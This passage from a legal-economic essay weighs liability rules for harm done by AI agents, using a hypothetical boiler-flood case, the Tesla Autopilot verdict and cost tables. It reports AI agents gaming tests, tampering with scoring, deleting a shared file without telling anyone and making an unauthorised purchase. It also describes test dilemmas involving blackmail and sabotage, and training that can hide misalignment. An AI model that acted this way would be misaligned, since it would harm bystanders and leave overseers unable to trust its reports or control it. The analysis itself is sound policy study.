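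Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claims for defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but allowed those over Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings (Fortune, 2025). One reason she allowed them, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, was that drivers could turn Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, including on the road where McGee crashed.

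In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July in support of Tesla, describes the three safer designs that the victims had proposed: blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, using a camera to check that the driver was watching, or making the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the maker built the car. The Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that McGee was pressing the accelerator, and that more automatic braking would make cars stop for hazards that did not exist.

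The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). A Florida bill to limit such liability failed in committee in March, Electrek reported. No ruling on the appeal had appeared by early December. Verdicts of this kind are still rare, partly because companies settle. In September 2026, Carscoops reported that Tesla had settled another Autopilot case just before a jury could decide it.

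The three proposed designs concerned where the system would run, who was watching it and what would stop it, so the victims did not have to show how Tesla should have trained its software to drive. The clinic could make similar proposals, and its case is stronger in one respect, because no one was overriding the agent, whereas McGee was pressing the accelerator. But the building firm had left the agent able to operate the boiler switch, and a jury might assign most of the fault to the firm, as the Tesla jury did to McGee. In a state where each party pays only its own share of the damages, the clinic would then lose any part of the firm's share that the firm could not pay.

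### Making the manufacturer pay without a defect

Abraham and Rabin propose a national fund, financed by manufacturers, to compensate anyone who suffers a bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated vehicle, whether or not the vehicle was defective. Victims would receive their medical costs and lost wages, plus fixed sums for serious pain and suffering, but could not sue over a defect. The system would begin when about 25% of registered vehicles could drive themselves without needing a human to take over, which is still a long way off.

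They chose manufacturers over owners because owners would not control how the car drives. A manufacturer can compare the cost of a safer design with the cost of the injuries it would prevent. It would also have a reason to look for ways to prevent accidents that nobody can yet avoid. Negligence law does not provide that reason. The price of each car would include the cost of its accidents, so people would not buy too many cars.

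The fund would not pay for injuries caused by an owner's own carelessness, such as failing to install updates or tampering with the software, but the fund would have to prove the carelessness. It would also exclude property damage, because most owners already insure against it. The same system applied to AI agents would therefore not cover the clinic's loss.

An article published by the Cato Institute goes further and proposes making carmakers pay for accidents involving all cars, including those with human drivers. Walker Smith (2017), by contrast, argued that existing product liability law could probably handle automated driving.

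In *Commuting to Mars* (2019), law professor Ryan Calo called the proposal sensible for the way people use cars today, but doubted that people would keep using them that way. He recalled that in the 1990s the U.S. Department of Transportation expected most of the intelligence to be in roads rather than cars. He expected technology companies or cities to own fleets of driverless cars, which would blur the line between manufacturer and owner. A single national rule would stop states from experimenting, even though workers' compensation, the model for the proposal, developed state by state. Calo also asked why a system justified by the difficulty of judging algorithms should cover cars but not robots.

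Abraham and Rabin replied in *The Future is Almost Here* (2019) that waiting is also a choice, because it leaves product liability law to govern cases it handles badly. They added that if Google or Uber came to dominate the business, the law could make them pay instead of the carmakers. The 25% threshold would give everyone time to see how the industry developed, and American legislatures usually deal with one kind of accident at a time.

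This answer works fairly well for cars, because every car has a manufacturer, whoever owns it. Calo's doubts apply more strongly to AI agents, whose uses vary far more. Sometimes the developer and the deployer are the same company, as OpenAI was in the Medicare breach, and then holding either one liable has the same result. In the clinic's case they were separate, and the building firm had far more control over its agent than a passenger has over a driverless car.

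### Developer or deployer

The case for holding developers liable is that they control training, which courts find hard to judge. They can also correct every copy at once and learn about failures from all their customers. The case for holding deployers liable is that they choose the task and the permissions. If the developer paid for every accident and charged everyone the same price, a firm that used the model to schedule window cleaning would subsidize one that used it to run boilers.

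Suppose the developer can halve the risk of a flood by spending $30 per customer on training, and the firm can halve it again with a $20 setting that blocks boiler shutdowns. Together these cut the expected harm from $200 to $50, and each saves more than it costs. If only the developer is liable, it will pay for the training, but the firm has no legal reason to buy the setting. If only the firm is liable, it will buy the setting, but whether the developer pays for the training depends on what the firm can demand in its contract.

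Splitting every loss equally would not solve this. Once the firm has the setting, the training prevents another $50 of harm but saves the developer only $25, which is less than the training costs.

Abraham and Rabin's exception for careless owners suggests a better rule. The developer would pay for harm to outsiders unless it proved that the deployer had been careless with the task or the permissions, in which case the deployer would pay. The deploying firm would buy the $20 setting, because a court can easily see whether it did. The developer would then face the remaining $100 and would spend $30 to halve it, and no court would have to evaluate its training. The clinic could still collect from the firm first, as victims can from car-sharing platforms in California, and the firm would then have to recover the money from the developer.

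This rule depends on a clear standard for deployers. If, after a flood, courts held that deployers had been careless to grant the agent any permission involved, the developer would rarely pay and would have little reason to train its models better. The rule also suits developers that host their own agents better than those that publish their models' weights. A developer that gives its model away has no sales revenue from it to cover flood damage, and a firm that has retrained its copy may have undone the safety training itself.

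## How much a deployer would spend on alignment under each rule

A firm's largest risk may be a failure in many buildings at once. Suppose the building firm's agent could misread a forecast and shut off the boilers in fifty buildings on one freezing night. The neighbors would lose $200,000 per building, or $10 million in total. The firm can choose to spend nothing on prevention, $100,000 a year on a better model and a trial every autumn, or $250,000 a year on those measures plus staff who watch the agent day and night.

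| Yearly spending | Yearly chance of the failure | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $250,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $350,000 |

These figures are fictional. The middle option is best, because the first $100,000 prevents $300,000 of expected harm and the next $150,000 prevents only another $100,000. If the firm must pay for the whole loss whether or not it was careless, the last column is also the firm's own yearly cost, so it spends $100,000. As in Shavell's driving example, no court has to work out the best level of care.

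### The one-third threshold

Suppose the firm expects to pay only a share *s* of the loss. Without precautions, it expects to pay *s* × $500,000. With the $100,000 option, it expects to pay $100,000 + *s* × $200,000. The precautions are worth buying only if *s* × $300,000 is more than $100,000, so *s* must be more than one third. If *s* is lower, the firm spends nothing on precautions.

If deployers had a $600,000 cap, like Florida's for people who lend out cars, the firm would pay only 6% of the loss. Precautions costing $100,000 would cut its expected payment from $30,000 to $12,000, saving it $18,000. A firm with no cap but only $2 million in assets and insurance would save $60,000. If a rule made the firm pay in full but covered only a quarter of failures, it would save $75,000. All three savings are less than the precautions cost, so the firm would spend nothing in each case.

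Smaller discounts can combine to have the same effect. If a scheme makes the firm pay two-thirds of each loss, applies to three-quarters of failures and leads to payment in only 60% of those, the firm bears 30% of the harm. Any one of these limits alone would have left it with enough liability to make the precautions worth buying.

In the example of a rule that covers a quarter of failures, the precautions prevent covered and uncovered failures at the same rate. If they instead prevented every covered failure, they would save the firm $125,000 and be worth buying. A legislature willing to cover only some harms should therefore choose the ones that deployers can do most to prevent.

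The firm's own losses also count toward the one third. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a customer-service chatbot at Cursor, which sells a coding assistant. In April 2025 the chatbot invented a policy of one device per subscription, and many customers canceled. Cursor apologized, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies. The cancellations gave it a reason to fix the problem even if nobody sued. If the building firm would lose $2 million in contracts after a mass flood, a rule that made it pay another $1.4 million would be enough. But the flooded neighbors are not the firm's customers, so they have no contracts to cancel.

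A firm that expects to pay more than one and a half times the loss, perhaps because of punitive damages, will buy the $250,000 option, which costs $50,000 more than the best choice once the harm is included. The firm makes the best choice if it expects to pay between one third and one and a half times the loss, so a court could misjudge the damages quite badly without changing what the firm buys.

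These limits would change with different figures. The lower limit is the cost of a precaution divided by the expected harm it prevents. A $10,000 lock that prevented the same $300,000 of harm would be worth buying even under a $600,000 cap. Under weak rules, deployers will therefore still buy cheap locks but not expensive training. A firm with many small precautions would drop the least cost-effective ones first, rather than all of them at once.

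Whatever the figures, a firm that can and must pay for all the harm has reason to choose the level of spending with the lowest total cost. If it must pay for only a fixed share of the harm, it never has reason to spend more than that.

### Negligence when courts see only part of the care

If a court could see all the firm's precautions and required the $100,000 option, a negligence rule would also lead the firm to take that option. The firm would spend $100,000 and owe nothing, instead of facing $500,000 in expected liability.

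An accurate negligence rule would give even some firms that are close to judgment-proof enough reason to take precautions, an advantage that Shavell identified. A firm with $2.5 million would expect to lose $125,000 a year if it were careless, so it would rather spend $100,000 on precautions and avoid liability. Under strict liability, the same precautions would save it only $75,000, so it would not buy them. In this example, a firm would need more than about $3.3 million for the precautions to be worth buying under strict liability, but only $2 million under an accurate negligence rule.

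But courts can observe some precautions much more easily than others. Suppose the firm can spend $40,000 on records showing that an employee approved every boiler command. Employees approve most commands without reading them, so the chance of the failure falls only to 4%. If a court accepts the records as reasonable care, the firm spends $40,000 and owes nothing, while its neighbors bear $400,000 in expected harm. The total cost is $440,000, compared with $300,000 for the best option.

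A firm that bought the better model but kept no approval records might still lose in court. It would then face $300,000 in costs, more than seven times what the records cost. The rule would reward keeping records, the less effective precaution, and could lead firms to spend less on better models.

Random mistakes by courts do less damage. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) models courts that have only imperfect evidence of a defendant's care, so careful defendants sometimes lose. Suppose courts find the firm negligent in 80% of failures if it spent nothing and in 20% if it spent $100,000. Spending the money cuts its expected liability from $400,000 to $40,000, so the precautions are well worth buying. A negligence rule can therefore still encourage precautions when courts make many mistakes, as long as real precautions improve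 the firm's chances in court. Testing the failed model in a simulator would help ensure that they do.

### Flat premiums and discounts

Insurance can remove the incentive to spend on alignment even when the liability rule is right. If an insurer covers the whole $10 million and charges every building firm $500,000, each firm pays the same whatever it does, so it spends nothing on alignment. A compensation fund that charged every deployer the same fee would have the same effect.

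If the insurer charged $500,000 without the precautions and $200,000 with them, the firm would buy them to save $300,000 on its premium. Any discount above $100,000 would be enough, so the insurer would not need to pass on the full reduction in risk. This would also work for a firm with $2 million if the law required it to buy full coverage.

An insurer that cannot tell which firms are careful could make each firm pay the first $4 million of any loss. The precautions would then save the firm $120,000 even with a flat premium. But a firm with only $2 million could not pay that much, so its insurer would have to learn how the firm's AI agent behaves. Cohen and Dehejia's study suggests that insured drivers may take less care, but it cannot show how well a premium discount would work for AI.

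### Agents that are not worth their risk

Suppose the agent saves the firm $250,000 a year before the cost of precautions and liability. Even with the best precautions, the precautions and the remaining harm together cost $300,000 a year. Under full liability, the firm stops using the agent. Under an accurate negligence rule, the firm pays only for the precautions and keeps using the agent, which leaves society as a whole $50,000 a year worse off. If the firm is exempt from liability, it keeps using the agent and spends nothing on precautions, and the net loss rises to $250,000 a year. As with the car trips in Shavell's example, negligence leads to proper care but too much activity.

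The common objection that liability slows the adoption of useful technology can be correct when some of the benefits go to outsiders, because a firm counts only the benefits it receives itself. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence takes more account of benefits to outsiders. If the agent also reduced pollution by an amount worth $80,000 to other people, its total benefit would be $330,000 and it would be worth using. Full liability would still stop the firm from using it, but an accurate negligence rule would not.

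An exemption is a poor way to reward such benefits, because it is worth most to the most dangerous users. It would save the firm $500,000 in expected liability if it took no precautions but only $200,000 if it took the best ones. A government that valued the cleaner air could instead pay the firm $80,000 for it and keep full liability. The firm would then use the agent and still have reason to buy the precautions. Someone would have to measure the benefit, though, which would be difficult if it consisted mainly of what other firms learned from early mistakes.

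Strict liability can also favor older methods if it applies only to new ones. Suppose human caretakers would have a 3% yearly chance of causing the same $10 million loss, but the firm would have to pay only if they were careless, as they are in a third of cases. Its expected liability would be $100,000 a year. With the agent, the firm would bear the full $300,000 yearly cost of harm and precautions under strict liability. That total is the same with caretakers, but the firm would keep them unless the agent saved it more than $200,000 a year in other costs. A law that made firms pay for floods from frozen pipes whether a person or an agent had turned off the heat would avoid this problem.

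Haykel discusses another compromise, which would give companies immunity if they accepted outside audits and disclosed information about their systems. This could encourage developers to look for problems they would otherwise prefer not to find. Its effect on care would depend on what the auditors required. If they insisted on the $100,000 precautions, the firm would buy them, but if they accepted approval records, it would buy only those. Either way, the firm would keep using an agent worth $250,000, because its neighbors would bear the remaining risk.

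### Whether deployers can reduce the risk

Liability can change a deployer's precautions only if effective ones are available to the deployer. The best evidence that they exist comes from comparisons of models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched on December 1, 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios.

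*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The building firm's agent behaved similarly when it pursued lower energy costs at a neighbor's expense.

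Models from the same developer also differed widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. Small differences are less reliable. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 ran from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer should not pay much for a gap of two or three points.

The best model also depends on the danger. In tests of prompt injection, attacks succeeded least often against Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%), according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). A firm whose agent reads emails from strangers might reasonably choose a different model than a firm whose agent reads only its own sensors. None of Gray Swan's scores measures the chance of a flood, and although the company pays for its public tests itself, it also sells private tests to developers.

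A more capable model is not necessarily more honest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The institute found no link between cheating and capability, according to CyberScoop, and researchers suspect that training methods are responsible. A deployer can therefore choose among trained models but cannot fix their training, and paying more may buy only greater capability.

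Deployers can also give clearer instructions, though agents don't always follow them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Adding rules against cheating and a warning that cheating would mean failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more with these instructions, and some cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own systems. The building firm's order never to touch the boilers may have been worth giving, but the firm needed to test whether its agent obeyed.

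### When a better score does not mean a safer agent

If courts, insurers and customers reward good test scores, developers will have reason to train for the tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Anthropic on the effects of such training. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by unethical means such as blackmail or sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of runs.

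Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well cut its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

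Another method used conversations in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas. With roughly one twenty-eighth as much training text as the largest set of imitation tests, it did about as well on the test and better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

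A deployer could therefore pay $100,000 for a better score and get little protection. If training for the test cut the risk of the boiler failure only from 5% to 4.5%, it would prevent $50,000 of expected harm. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but a developer that knew the general format could still write similar ones. A buyer or insurer would learn more from several unfamiliar tests, including some that simulate the buyer's own boilers.

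### Paying the developer for a safer agent

A deployer that bears the full loss has reason to pay for better training even if the developer has no liability. Cutting the risk from 5% to 2% saves the building firm $300,000 a year. If the safer model costs the developer $100,000 more per customer, both companies gain if the firm pays between $100,000 and $300,000 extra for it. Coase described this kind of bargain between railroads and farmers.

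The bargain can fail because the firm cannot judge what it is buying. OpenAI designed its agent Operator to ask before making purchases, but Haykel recounts that in February 2025 Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. The reporter could not have discovered the flaw by reading about the safeguard. If every developer can promise a 2% risk, a careful firm may refuse to pay extra for the promise.

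A guarantee to reimburse the firm for any flood would be more convincing. It would cost the developer an expected $200,000 a year if the model had a 2% risk and $500,000 if it had a 5% risk, so a developer with the worse model would lose money by offering the same terms at the same price. The guarantee is useful only if the developer could still pay after a faulty update affected many customers at once.

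The firm will also offer too little for the safer model if it does not bear enough of the loss. With only $2 million at risk, it would pay at most $60,000, which is less than the developer's extra cost.

Differences among customers can prevent a deal too. Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 customers run boilers and the rest schedule window cleaning. Better training would cost $20 million a year. The boiler firms could pay $200,000 each and still gain, but the developer would have to be able to charge them separately. If it had to charge everyone the same, each customer's price would rise by $20,000 a year, and many of the window cleaners might leave. If the developer gave the improved model to every customer, each boiler firm would also prefer to let the others pay for it.

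Where such problems are common, making the deployer liable will not be enough to improve training. The developer needs some liability of its own.

### When both companies are liable

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, even one that was only slightly at fault. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* explains that this rule suits cases where one party can supervise the others, such as a main contractor on a building site. Making each party pay only its own share may be better when the parties act independently. A developer that hosts an agent can see some of what the deployer allows the agent to do, but the deployer can rarely supervise how the developer trains the agent.

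Carvell and colleagues show why no way of dividing the damages always works when courts can't measure care perfectly. Suppose either a lock on the boilers or better training would have prevented the $10 million failure, and neither company took its precaution. Each company could have prevented the whole loss by itself, so giving both the right incentive would require charging each of them $10 million, or $20 million in total. If they split the actual loss, each faces too little liability. If the victims always collect from the richer company, it may take too much care while the other takes too little.

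In other accidents, one careless party is enough to cause most of the harm. A single careless mechanic can cause a plane crash, for example, so a second mechanic's mistake may add little. When both are careless, the ideal payments add up to less than the loss.

Most American states have restricted joint and several liability, often by making a defendant liable for the full damages only if it bears at least half the fault. Carvell and colleagues used death certificates to study how these restrictions affected accidental deaths from 1981 to 2004. They excluded car crashes, which many other laws affect, and overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. They also controlled for differences between states and for each state's own trend.

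The restrictions were associated with 2.8% to 3.4% fewer deaths, which would have been roughly 1,400 to 1,700 fewer deaths a year if every state had adopted them. The reduction was about 4.6% where the restrictions had been in force for more than five years. Deaths fell mostly among young children and people aged 65 and over, and changed little among working-age adults.

This result is surprising because the reforms reduced what some defendants had to pay. Carvell and colleagues suggest that wealthy defendants gained a reason to bring others into court, so people whom victims had previously ignored took more care. Even a person without money would want to avoid the trouble of a lawsuit. The explanation is plausible, but the study measured deaths rather than precautions. Earlier research had found no significant effect, which Carvell and colleagues attribute mainly to how that research treated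 overdoses.

Their other results give mixed support to the threshold calculation. Reforms that subtracted a victim's insurance payments from the damages were associated with about 4.5% more deaths, as one would expect if defendants took less care when they owed less. But caps on damages for pain and suffering had little measurable effect, perhaps because few defendants expected awards large enough to reach the caps.

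The study is a reason not to make the richest company pay for all the harm an AI agent causes. If a wealthy developer always paid, the building firm could leave the boiler switch unprotected. Dividing the loss among too many companies is also risky. The firm would still buy the $100,000 precautions if it owed half the loss, but not if a sensor maker and a weather company also shared the blame and its share fell to a quarter. Letting the neighbors collect the full amount from one company would protect them, and that company could then recover money from the others. The final shares would not have to be settled in advance.

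### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the $10 million example and assumes that the firm can pay in full unless noted otherwise. For rules that require careless conduct by the agent, the table also assumes that courts compare the agent with a careful caretaker and find fault in three-quarters of failures.

| Rule | Who pays | What the victim must prove | What the firm would buy | What weakens or distorts the incentive |
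|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deodand, or an A-corp without enough money | The owner, up to the value of the object or fund | That the object or agent caused the harm | Nothing if less than about $3.3 million is at risk | The amount at risk has little to do with the harm |
| Ordinary negligence | The careless firm or developer | A careless human decision that caused the harm | $40,000 of approval records, if courts accept them | Courts see little of the training |
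| Employer's liability, extended to software | The deployer | Careless conduct within the scope of the job | The $100,000 option | Disputes over scope, and tasks no human does |
| Spark statute, adapted to agents | The deployer | That the agent caused a listed harm | The $100,000 option | Harms missing from the list |
| Fellow-servant rule | The injured worker | No claim for a coworker's carelessness | Nothing, unless wages reflect the risk | Workers often cannot watch one another |
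| Workers' compensation | The employer | An injury on the job | The $100,000 option, if payments cover two-thirds of the loss | Flat premiums |
| Required safeguard, like the railroad coupler | The firm whose safeguard was missing or failed | That this caused the harm | The required lock | The agent may get around the lock |
| Elevator owner's utmost care | The deployer | That it left out a practicable precaution | Possibly the $250,000 option | Pressure to buy wasteful precautions |
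| Non-delegable duty | The deployer, which may recover from the developer | Carelessness by either company | Visible precautions, and a developer able to reimburse it | Contracts that limit reimbursement |
| Florida's dangerous instrumentality doctrine | Whoever entrusted the machine to the agent | Permission and careless conduct | The $100,000 option, or nothing under a $600,000 cap | Uncertainty about which machines count |
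| Family purpose doctrine, extended to firms | The firm, as head of household | Supply, control, purpose and careless conduct | The $100,000 option, but only by a small margin if, as in the earlier example, victims have an 80% chance of proving each of the first three elements | Each element gives the firm a defense |
| Owner-consent statute | The legal owner | Permission and careless conduct | The $100,000 option, if the firm counts as owner and there is no low cap | The developer may be the legal owner |
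| Rental-style exemption, applied to deployers | The deployer only if it was careless itself | The deployer's own carelessness | $40,000 of approval records, if courts accept them | Neighbors bear the remaining risk |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, with premiums from the firm | Whatever the liability rule requires | The $100,000 option, if the discount is larger than its cost | Flat premiums, and training aimed at test scores |
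| Product liability for design | The developer | A defect, usually with a safer alternative | Only what its contract requires; the developer would add locks | Better training is hard to prove, and the firm may leave permissions open |
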